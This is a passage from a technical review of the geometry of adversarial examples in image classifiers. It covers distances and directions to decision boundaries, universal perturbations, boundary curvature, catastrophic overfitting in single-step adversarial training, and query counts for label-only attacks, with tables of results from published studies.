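The theory suggests two remedies: smaller initial weights and L2 regularisation, which shrinks the frozen part a little at every training step. Melamed and colleagues tried smaller initial weights in a three-layer network, using points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits reduced to 32 principal components. As they shrank the first layer's initial weights, unconstrained and off-manifold PGD attacks had to move points farther to cross the boundary, while the distance for on-manifold attacks hardly changed. Because they knew the manifold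 exactly and changed only the initial weights, this is the most direct evidence that off-manifold slopes can bring the boundary close.

### Small offsets between clusters

Haldar, Xing and Song object that, with a logistic loss, the weights within the subspace keep growing without limit as training continues, so the frozen weights eventually become negligible by comparison. They concede that real training stops long before that.

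In their own theory, a remaining source of vulnerability is the small random offset from the manifold that each cluster of data has. Because the offset is constant within a cluster, weights along it act as an extra bias term, and training uses them. An attacker can exploit the same weights by moving the input along the sum of the offsets, each multiplied by its cluster's label. As the codimension grows, the bound on the L2 size of this attack falls and then levels off. The bound on its L∞ size goes to zero, because a change of limited L2 size spreads over more coordinates.

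The offsets also connect the two readings of the mislabelled-image experiment. They are off-manifold in Haldar and colleagues' sense, but they differ between classes, so they are faint patterns that predict the label, much like non-robust features. The attack direction depends on the data, not the initial weights, so networks trained on the same data would share it. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

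In simulations with k = 100, increasing d made unconstrained attacks move further off the manifold. Smaller initial weights or weight decay improved robustness only slightly, which fits the explanation based on offsets better than the one based on frozen weights. On MNIST, adding a border of constant grey pixels reduced the L2 size needed for a successful attack until it levelled off, as the theory predicts. For pictures of dogs and churches, raising the resolution from 64 to 320 pixels per edge barely changed the estimates of k but made networks with 99% accuracy easier to fool in L∞. The √d growth of gradients found by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also predicts this L∞ result, so the L2 result is more specific evidence for the theory.

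Both theories describe flat pieces of manifold and two-layer networks, and neither derives the dimples. Melamed and colleagues leave open which curved manifolds, data distributions and networks produce small adversarial perturbations perpendicular to the data.

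## How many directions lead to the boundary

If the decision boundary passes 0.1 from an image, the nearby part could be the tip of a thin spike, which an attacker would have to aim precisely to hit, or part of a broad wall, which an attacker could reach by many routes. Researchers tell the two apart by counting independent directions. The "number of steps" here means either the number of mutually perpendicular directions that reach the boundary within a given length or the number of directions an attacker must be free to combine to reach it. Distances are L2 unless another norm is given, and k is the number of directions open to the attacker, not the dimension of the data manifold.

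### Why random noise is so weak

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied an attacker who can combine only k randomly chosen directions. They call the result semi-random noise, because the subspace (all combinations of the k directions) is random but the attacker picks the best change within it. This is ordinary random noise when k = 1 and an unrestricted attack when k equals the input dimension d.

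Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance D, and let n be the unit vector perpendicular to it. The shortest path to the boundary within the subspace follows Pn, the projection of n onto the subspace. The cosine of the angle between this path and n is ‖Pn‖, so the path's length is D/‖Pn‖.

Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace gives the same spread of lengths as projecting a random vector onto the first k coordinates. For a vector of length 1, each squared coordinate averages 1/d, so k of them add up to about k/d. The length of Pn is therefore about √(k/d), and the distance within the subspace is about

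D √(d/k)

For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) at distance 0.1 from the boundary, this gives:

| Random directions the attacker can combine | Distance as a multiple of D | Distance | Typical change per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 5.5 | 25 grey levels |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 2.5 grey levels |
| 3,072 (all) | 1 | 0.1 | under half a grey level |

Random noise must be heavy enough to look like static before it crosses a boundary that a carefully chosen change can cross invisibly. Along a single random line, the distance to the boundary is typically about 55 times the shortest distance, but it varies widely, and for half of all lines it is more than 82 times. If the change can combine 100 random directions, about 3% of the total, the factor falls to about 5.5. It is also much more predictable, within about 15% of 5.5 for 95% of such subspaces.

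The rule can fail when the boundary is curved, because an attacker in a random subspace moves mostly parallel to the boundary. Over a parallel distance of D√(d/k), a boundary with curvature κ bends by about κD²d/(2k). The flat estimate is good only if this bend is much smaller than D, so κD must be much smaller than k/d. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem requires κD to be at most 0.2k/d, and less when k is small. For 100 directions on CIFAR-10, the boundary's radius of curvature must therefore be at least 154 times D. For a single direction, it must be at least 15,360 times D. When D is 0.1, that is a radius of at least 1,536, while the diagonal of the whole cube of possible images is only 55.

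In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues found that real networks followed the rule closely. They measured the distances for 1,000 images on each of four networks, in random subspaces with as few as one hundredth of the input dimensions. The rule predicts a factor of 10 at that size, and the averages were 10.4 for two ImageNet networks, 10.5 for an MNIST network and 11.0 for a CIFAR-10 network. These averages do not cover single random directions, for which the theorem requires the flattest boundary.

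The subspace does not have to be fully random. In one demonstration, it consisted of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. It had one direction for every 228 input coordinates. An imperceptible combination of the words made the network label a photograph "pineapple".

### From distances to success rates

If an attacker can alter only k of d coordinates, chosen at random, by ε each, a linear score shifts by about k/d as much as it would under a full L∞ attack with the same ε. The ε needed to cross the boundary therefore grows as d/k, while the L2 size needed grows as √(d/k). For example, an attacker who controls 1% of the coordinates needs 100 times the usual L∞ size but only 10 times the usual L2 size.

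In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested both rules with PGD on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each subspace size, they plotted the attack's success rate against ε. The curves differed widely until they multiplied ε by k/d for L∞ or by √(k/d) for L2, after which the curves almost coincided. Success fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. That threshold varies with the size of the attack, since an L∞ attack ten times as large as necessary can lose 90% of the coordinates and still succeed.

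The rule does not hold for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The best L1 attack against a linear score changes only the most influential coordinate, and a random subset of coordinates might not include it.

Godfrey and colleagues regard the match as support for the linear explanation, because the rule follows from a linear score. The concentration theorem for the cube, which Shafahi and colleagues proved in 2018, would imply that success does not depend on k in either L2 or L∞. Godfrey and colleagues do not call the mismatch a contradiction, since the theorem was meant to prove that adversarial examples exist and its inequalities may be loose.

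In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) used the distances to derive guarantees about the share of inputs that an attacker can fool. They wanted to explain why attacks without access to the gradient need so few queries. One such attack, SimBA, changed as few as 1,665 random coordinates of an ImageNet photograph, about 1% of the total, and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time.

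For a linear classifier, a change of length ε within the subspace can fool the classifier on every input whose distance to the boundary is at most ε‖Pn‖. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed in 10,000 dimensions, with a typical length of 100, and the boundary passes through the centre. With 100 random directions and ε = 10, an attacker can cross the boundary from distances up to about 1, which covers 68% of the inputs. The formal guarantee is weaker because it allows for unlucky subspaces. For example, it covers 52% of inputs for about 98% of subspaces.

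For nonlinear classifiers, Dohmatob and colleagues assume three things:

- The part of the gradient inside the subspace has at least a fraction α of the gradient's full length, for all but a share δ of inputs.
- The gradient has at least length β, for all but a share γ of inputs.
- The gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance.

After a move of length s along the part of the gradient inside the subspace, the score is at most

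f(x) − sα‖∇f(x)‖ + Ls²/2

If s is at most α‖∇f(x)‖/L, the last term cancels no more than half of the reduction. For any ε up to αβ/L, the average share of inputs that the attacker can fool is therefore at least

(share of inputs with f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ

The bound holds only with the limit on ε, because if the wrong class occupied only a small ball, most lines through the input would miss it, however far the attacker moved. Dohmatob and colleagues report that the bounds were close to the actual fooling rates on synthetic and real data.

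### Many perpendicular routes to one flat wall

Even a flat boundary, which has only one perpendicular, can be reached along many mutually perpendicular directions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, worked out how many. A change of length ε reaches a flat boundary at distance D only if the cosine of its angle to the perpendicular is at least D/ε. For a set of mutually perpendicular directions, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1. The number of directions that succeed is therefore at most

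(ε/D)²

rounded down, and never more than d. For example, if D = 1 and ε = 5, an attacker can arrange 25 perpendicular directions evenly around the shortest route, each with a cosine of 1/5. Doubling ε would allow 100, so a count of directions means little without the size limit.

Tramèr and colleagues applied the same formula to the loss, with the loss gradient in place of the perpendicular, and counted how many of the resulting directions fooled a network. They then tried the successful directions on a second network. The table gives averages for MNIST with ε = 5. The last two columns show how often a random combination of the directions, also of length 5, fooled each network.

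| Networks | Directions that fooled the first | Directions that also fooled the second | Combinations, first network | Combinations, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

For the most vulnerable digits, more than 200 directions led to the boundary. A flat boundary would explain why combinations of these directions with positive weights also succeed, since each combination is at least as well aligned with the perpendicular to the boundary as its least aligned direction. Combinations with random signs would point away from a flat boundary half the time.

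Paiton and colleagues identified a flaw in these counts in 2026. Tramèr and colleagues built perpendicular directions and then clipped the pixels to the valid range, which changes the angles. When Paiton and colleagues repeated this on 100 MNIST digits, no pair of directions was still perpendicular after clipping. The original experiment therefore shows that many different changes fool the model, but 44 and 25 are not reliable estimates of the dimension. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the count to L∞ by using perpendicular directions made only of +1s and −1s. With k such directions, each can have a cosine of 1/√k with the sign of the gradient, which is the same trade-off as in L2.

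Perturbations transfer easily between networks whose boundaries are in nearly the same place. Tramèr and colleagues measured this on MNIST by moving each digit in the direction of its adversarial example. The first network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. When the second network had been adversarially trained, the gap was 0.63, still small enough for a change of length 5 to cross both boundaries. On a modified version of MNIST, however, perturbations did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier.

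On ImageNet, however, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular. This does not rule out shared directions, because small departures from perpendicular matter in 150,528 dimensions, where two random directions have a cosine of about 0.003. A direction with a cosine of 0.05 to the gradient is also almost perpendicular to it, but would reach a flat boundary at 20 times the shortest distance, compared with 388 times for a random direction.

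### One change that fools a network on most images

A universal perturbation is a single change that alters a network's label on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, construct one as follows:

1. Start with a change v of zero and go through a set of training images.
2. If adding v does not change an image's label, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that does, and add it to v.
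3. If v now exceeds the size limit, project it back within the limit.
4. Repeat until v fools the desired share of the images.

Perturbations computed from 10,000 training images, with an L∞ limit of 10 grey levels, changed the predicted labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. Even a perturbation computed from 500 training images, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of new photographs. Perturbations made for one network also changed 39% to 74% of the labels assigned by five others.

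Universal perturbations are longer than ones made for a single image, but much shorter than random noise would have to be. Their L2 length was limited to 4% of a typical image's, which is about 15 times the average shortest change DeepFool had found for CaffeNet and 21 times the average for GoogLeNet. Perturbations within this limit fooled the two networks on 86% and 82% of images, respectively. A random perturbation should have to be about 388 times as long as the shortest change. If the shortest changes for different images were spread evenly over K dimensions, one fixed change within those dimensions would have to be about √K times as long. Factors of 15 and 21 then suggest, very roughly, a few hundred shared dimensions out of 150,528.

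Other researchers looked for the directions that perturbations share. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) collected the perturbations for many images in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much the perturbations have in common along each direction. The singular values fell quickly, so most perturbations lay close to a small subspace. They fell more slowly for adversarially trained networks, whose perturbations had no common direction. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) used a related method to build universal perturbations from relatively few images, by finding the input directions that most affect a network's internal layers.

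The fooling bound of Dohmatob and colleagues also covers this case. If ten directions account for 90% of the total variation in the gradient's direction across images, their theorem implies that for at least 87% of images, the part of the gradient within those ten directions has at least half the gradient's full length. An attacker can then do well with ten directions instead of 150,528.

Shared perpendiculars alone do not explain fooling rates above 80%. A single flat boundary lies on only one side of an image, so if v moves half of the images towards their boundaries, it may move the other half away. The rates may be higher because some labels occupy very large regions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation sends most images to a few dominant labels, although its construction did not specify them. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer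 Vision* (2018) recounts a later explanation from the same group, that the boundary curves around images along certain shared directions, so a move either way along one of these directions can cross it.

Training on universal perturbations gave limited protection. A newly computed perturbation still fooled one network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%, after five more passes through training data that included ten universal perturbations. Networks may need the directions that attackers exploit in order to be accurate. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes work by Jetley and colleagues in which the directions that made networks accurate also made them vulnerable.

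### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed search around individual images, repeatedly looking for the shortest change perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Every search kept the pixels within the valid range, which avoids the clipping problem. The method is greedy because it never revises an earlier choice.

Paiton and colleagues' test is stricter than Tramèr and colleagues' count, which can find many directions to a single flat boundary where a greedy search would find only one. Paiton and colleagues still found 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They stopped at 50 because of the computation required.

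The table compares two copies of ResNet-50, one trained normally and one trained adversarially with an L2 limit of 0.5. It shows the share of the 100 images for which the first and tenth directions reached the boundary within a given length. These shares were calculated from the published accuracies.

| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
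|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

For the ordinary network, the distance to the boundary was only moderately longer along the tenth direction than along the first. The distance kept growing up to the fiftieth direction, but more and more slowly, with most of the growth in the first few. People would start to notice the changes at about the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one.

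Paiton and colleagues also searched between the directions, because fifty separate spikes in the boundary could produce the same distances. In each subspace, they drew 100 random combinations of the directions and used binary search to find the boundary along each one. The distance to the boundary increased smoothly as they added directions. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either.

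These distances include only combinations for which the boundary lay within the valid pixel range. Those were at least 40% of the combinations for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary is therefore close in many combinations of the 50 directions, but not all. On MNIST, where most pixels are already black or white, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of digits.

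Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made the distances to it within a subspace more even. A wider mix of wrong labels also surrounded images from eight of the ten classes, all except birds and ships. In a larger network, a WideResNet-70, the mix widened for only six classes. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

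Paiton and colleagues regard two older hypotheses as refuted: Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, and a 2019 proposal by Yu and colleagues that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. The evidence against protrusions is strong, because a narrow protrusion would not be close in 50 perpendicular directions and in many combinations of them. Pockets are less completely ruled out, since the distance to the first crossing does not show how far the wrong region extends beyond it. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 experiment adds evidence against pockets, because the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes.

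The search's limits affect the numbers more than the conclusion. It covers 100 images and one training run of each CIFAR-10 network, and 50 directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 available. Each reported distance to the boundary is an upper bound because the optimiser may have missed a shorter change.

### How the boundary bends

Paiton and colleagues used the shape operator, a standard tool of differential geometry, to measure how much each part of the boundary bends, which the 50 directions do not show. The perpendicular to a curved boundary turns as a point moves along the surface, and the shape operator is a matrix that gives the rate of turning for every direction of movement. Its eigenvalues, called the principal curvatures, give the bending along a set of mutually perpendicular directions within the boundary. A boundary in CIFAR-10's input space has 3,071 principal curvatures at each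 point.

Let f be the score of the correct class minus that of its rival, and let H be the matrix of its second derivatives. The curvature along a direction u of length 1 within the boundary is

−(u · Hu) / ‖∇f‖

For example, the boundary of f = 4 − x₁² − x₂² is a circle of radius 2. At the point (2, 0), the gradient has length 4 and u = (0, 1) gives u · Hu = −2, so the curvature is 2/4 = 0.5, or 1 divided by the radius. Curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the input, as this circle does around points inside it, and negative where the boundary bends away from the input.

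The formula requires second derivatives, so Paiton and colleagues trained ResNets with smooth activation functions. They used 50 images and the first ten adversarial directions for each. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. The average curvature tended to be negative for ordinary networks, so the boundary bent away from the image more than around it. This does not rule out the curvature explanation of universal perturbations, which requires positive curvature only along some shared directions.

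The boundary also curved more near adversarial examples than midway between two test images, and much more within the adversarial directions than within random ones. The second difference would explain why Fawzi and colleagues' flat-boundary rule works so well in random subspaces, even though the greedy search finds a boundary that is clearly not flat. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially near images, but had less effect within random subspaces.

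Earlier measurements of curvature may need correction. Paiton and colleagues tested two published formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known, and found errors in both. The formula that Poole and colleagues used in 2016 was off by exactly the amount that one extra zero among the curvatures would produce, so it should be almost exact in 3,072 dimensions. The other formula, from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, was wrong by several orders of magnitude in some cases. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier authors may still have computed correct values for their own networks.

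### How much boundary lies near the data

Two boundaries can be equally close to an image but differ greatly in total size if one is smooth and the other crumpled. Burfitt and colleagues measured this size in 2026 as a (d − 1)-dimensional volume, the equivalent of surface area in ordinary space. They did not have to trace the surface, because the points within ε of a smooth boundary fill a volume of about 2ε times the boundary's own volume when ε is small, according to a formula Hermann Weyl published in 1939.

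The researchers drew 100,000 random points near the training images, applied one FGSM step of at most 0.003 per pixel to each, and counted how many labels changed. They repeated this around boundary points between training images of different classes. The count is a lower bound because FGSM can miss a boundary that is within reach.

Burfitt and colleagues compared networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. For convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the volume near the training images was smallest at or just below the amount of dropout that gave the best test accuracy. The volume between classes generally increased with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. The paper describes volume as inversely proportional to accuracy in convolutional networks, but the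 measurements support only the weaker claim that the volume near the training images is lowest around the best accuracy.

A boundary can have a small volume and still be close to the images. In the dimpled manifold model, an almost flat boundary passes just beside every image, and its volume is close to the smallest possible. Burfitt and colleagues did not test whether networks with less boundary near the data were harder to fool.

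## Counting the steps an attack takes on trained networks

Counting PGD steps until the label changes takes much less computation than searching numerically for the nearest boundary point. If the label changes after K steps of length α, the L∞ distance to the boundary is at most Kα. In this section, a "step" is one gradient step on the input, except in the part on attacks that use only labels, where it is one query to the model.

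### Why one long step can miss

Let f be the score of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival, so that the label changes when f falls below zero. After a move of length r in a direction u of length 1, the score is approximately

f(x) + r (∇f · u) + ½ c r²

where c is the second derivative of the score along u. A linear forecast leaves out the last term, so its error is about half the curvature of the score times r². If the attacker covers the same length in n steps and computes a new gradient each time, the errors add up to

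n × ½ c (r/n)² = ½ c r² / n

Ten steps therefore have about a tenth of the total error of one.

For example, suppose the score along the gradient direction is 0.35 − 4s + 10s², where s is the distance moved. The linear forecast for a single step of 0.4 is −1.25, well past the boundary, but the actual score there is 0.35, the same as at the start. The step crossed the region with the wrong label and came out on the other side. With steps of 0.1, the score is 0.05 after the first and −0.05 after the second, so the label changes.

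Curvature also changes the gradient's direction. FGSM fixes the sign of every coordinate's change at the start, so if the gradient in one coordinate changes sign partway, the rest of that coordinate's move works against the attack. PGD can correct its direction at the next step. In the random networks that Bubeck and colleagues studied, c is so small that one step is enough, but training can make c large.

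### Training against a single step

Training on FGSM examples requires a low loss at only two points per image, the image itself and the end of one long step. The network can achieve this by moving the decision boundary away from the image or, as in the example above, by bending the score so that the long step ends where the loss is low. Bending the score gives no protection against shorter steps. Bubeck and colleagues write that Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM training gave some robustness to one-step attacks, and that Mądry and colleagues later broke such networks with attacks that take many steps.

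The switch from the first solution to the second can be sudden, and researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and an L∞ limit of 8 grey levels. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, though the network still resisted FGSM. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction dropped from 0.82 to 0, so the single step no longer pointed towards the nearby errors.

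A short attack also did not reveal the collapse. Accuracy appeared to rise to 86% under three PGD steps of 2 grey levels. The images with the smallest lead for the correct class lost their robustness first.

Pan also explains that training does not undo the damage because returning to robust weights would barely change the loss. A network using a running average of the weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Pan therefore resets the weights to their average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. This prevented collapse in every run of a one-step method that also penalises differences between the scores of clean and altered images, but it failed for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts as well.

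*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the narrow range of directions that a single step explores. The evidence for this is mixed. The FGSM-trained network's predictions on altered images of one class were more uniform than the PGD-trained network's, but the perturbations were less alike.

Some networks trained with FGSM avoid this collapse. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM at a limit of 8 ended with almost no robustness to PGD. But fine-tuning only the bias terms of a Swin transformer, another type of image network, stayed stable at limits below 24, and fine-tuning small added layers instead stayed stable below 16. A network with few adjustable weights may be unable to bend its score enough to defeat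 the single step, but the two networks also differed in architecture and starting weights.

### Penalising curvature

If single-step attacks fail on a network because of curvature, penalising curvature should help. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a curvature penalty in 2019. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) includes two related methods. GradAlign penalises differences in direction between the gradients at neighbouring points, and ELLE encourages the loss to be locally linear. The table gives average accuracies over three runs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard set of different attacks that needs no tuning.

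| Training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 43.0% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 53.6% | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 32.5% | 49 min |
| LIET, the best one-step method under PGD | 80.7% | 56.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 min |
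| PGD | 85.4% | 48.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 min |

Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that was most accurate against ten-step PGD on held-out images, so the FGSM row describes a network from before any collapse. Aligning the gradients raised accuracy under AutoAttack by almost 11 points over plain FGSM training, but took nearly three times as long. The last row is the fairest comparison for the one-step methods, which also used averaged weights. LIET came within half a point of that row's accuracy under AutoAttack in well under half the time, so training against a single step can work if something else prevents the collapse. *SORA* (2026) lists other remedies, including stronger random noise before the step and a step length that adapts during training.

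ELLE's average is misleading because its accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 25 points across the three runs. The figures would fit two sound runs and a third that kept about 47% accuracy under ten steps, 37% under fifty and only 3% under AutoAttack. A network trained with a penalty on local non-linearity can therefore look robust to an attack that takes few steps and still fail against a stronger one.

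### How many steps a crossing takes

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) counted the steps an attack took to fool ImageNet and CIFAR networks. On an undefended ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the median was three steps of one grey level, so half of the images were within about three grey levels of the boundary in L∞. They then attacked twelve defended networks with up to 1,000 steps, each a quarter of the L∞ limit. Among the successful attacks, the median was three steps for eleven networks and two for the other.

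These medians leave out every image that never crossed, which was most of the correctly classified images on nearly all the defended networks. They therefore do not show that defended networks have boundaries as close as undefended ones. The step length also limits what the count can measure. After four steps, a coordinate can have reached its limit, and further steps only rearrange the changes within the allowed region. Some images need thousands of steps because the search is hard, even though their boundary is no farther away than the limit.

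*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) argues that step counts separate weak from robust networks better than loss curves do. Durgule tested three small Fashion-MNIST networks, one trained normally and two trained adversarially with L∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.2. Under an attack of size 0.1, the normal network usually failed at the first step. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses, but their accuracies under an attack of size 0.2 were 8% and 68%.

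That comparison mixes two attack sizes. Under attacks of size 0.1, the two networks' accuracies were 73% and 75%, so similar losses are unsurprising. At least 85% of the images the first network classified correctly, and at least 89% of the second's, were still classified correctly under that attack, so the step counts can differ for only a small minority of images. The experiment shows that step counts distinguish an undefended network from a defended one, but it is weak evidence that they can make finer distinctions.

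### Using the count to detect adversarial images

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, told natural images from adversarial ones using K, the smallest number of attack steps needed to change an image's label. They applied two tests to 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-101. A natural image should keep its label under random noise, and a gradient attack should need only a few steps to change that label.

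An adversarial image that has only just crossed the boundary fails the noise test. If the boundary is flat, noise returns such an image to its old label about half the time. According to the formula that Ford and colleagues tested in 2019, this falls to 1% when the image lies 2.3σ beyond the boundary, where σ is the noise's standard deviation per coordinate. To pass the test, an attacker has to push the image deeper into the wrong region, and an attack starting from that image then needs more steps to leave the region.

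Yu and colleagues' measurements followed this pattern. Natural images needed very few steps to reach a randomly chosen class, as did adversarial images made without regard to the noise test. For images made to resist noise, K started to rise once the attacker had spent about 100 steps making them. At 400 steps, the middle 40% of their K values hardly overlapped with the middle 40% for natural images, but the outer parts of the two distributions still overlapped, so no threshold separated them completely. Against attackers who knew about both tests, the detector caught at least 49% of adversarial images while wrongly rejecting 20% of natural ones.

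On CIFAR-10 the count was much less useful. The network was so confident about natural images that untargeted attacks on them took very many steps, and K for untargeted attacks detected no adversarial images. Other researchers later defeated the detector.

### Using the count in training

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD when an image crosses the decision boundary or a few steps later. Running PGD to the end can carry an image deep into another class's region, and training on it with its original label can then damage the boundary between the two classes. Stopping early avoids this and saves computation. As the network becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to cross the boundary, so the training examples automatically become harder.

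*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* runs all the steps but weights each example's loss according to its least number of steps κ, out of a maximum of K:

weight = ½ [ 1 + tanh( λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K) ) ]

With K = 10 and λ = 0, an example that crosses after 3 steps has a weight of 0.98, one that crosses after 7 has 0.02, and one that never crosses has 0.00005. The reasoning is that training should use a network's limited capacity on images near the boundary.

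The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies at the end of training for a wide residual network with an L∞ limit of 0.031. The last column comes from a re-evaluation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021), which used separate copies of the networks and multiplied all the class scores by 10 before computing the loss.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 5 starts of 40 steps | PGD, 20 steps, scores × 10 |
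|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 86.6% | 46.7% | 46.1% | 52.6% |
| Friendly | 88.2% | 46.8% | 45.8% | 68.6% |
| Geometry-aware | 85.5% | 53.8% | 50.3% | 43.9% |

Friendly training improved ordinary accuracy with little loss of robustness here. However, the best network from any point in friendly training scored 46.1% under the five-start attack, compared with 51.3% for the best network from standard training.

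Geometry-aware training lost its advantage in the re-evaluation, where its worst result, about 43%, was below the worst result for standard training. Multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change their order, so the boundary stays where it was and only the attack's path changes. The gradient of the usual loss averages over all the rival classes, weighted by their probabilities, so if those probabilities are nearly equal, the step doesn't head towards any particular rival. Larger scores concentrate the weight on the strongest rival. Using 200 finer steps without rescaling hardly lowered the accuracy, so a longer attack alone would not have revealed the weakness.

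*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* identifies another problem with the weights. The step count takes only a few values, and its maximum of 10 covers both safe images and some vulnerable ones that PGD failed to move across the boundary, so both kinds get almost no weight. The paper proposes instead using the probability of the correct label minus that of the most probable wrong label, which varies continuously and does not depend on an attack's path. But this is a difference between outputs, and the corresponding distance in the input also depends on how quickly those outputs change as the input changes.

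### Attacks that see only labels

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and repeatedly makes a small random move at a constant distance from the original image, followed by a smaller move towards it. It keeps each result only if the label is still wrong. The attack sets the length of the random moves by testing how flat the boundary is. Near a flat boundary, about half of the moves should stay misclassified, so a much lower share means the moves are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter.

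On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward passes. The final perturbations were similar in size. The typical change per colour value was about 0.0003 of the pixel range for the Boundary Attack and DeepFool, and 0.0005 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Using the gradient therefore required far fewer queries but did not lead to a much closer boundary point.

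Attacks use most of those queries to make the last small improvements. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, counted the queries that attacks on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet needed to reach an L2 distance of 10 or an L∞ distance of 8 grey levels.

| Attack | Norm | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 |
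| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 |

An L2 distance of 10 is an average change of 6 or 7 grey levels per colour value, about 80 times the size of the final change in the 2017 experiment. All these counts are still far below the 150,529 queries needed to estimate one gradient coordinate by coordinate. RayS needs so few queries because it changes all the pixels in a rectangular block together, which leaves far fewer directions to search.

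Label-only attacks also provide a check on gradient attacks. Defensive distillation, an early defence, made the network's probabilities so extreme that the loss gradient vanished and FGSM failed. Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack still reached the boundary of a distilled MNIST network, with a mean squared change per pixel of 0.0042, compared with 0.0036 for an ordinary network, so distillation had hidden the direction to the boundary without moving it much.

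### What else changes the count

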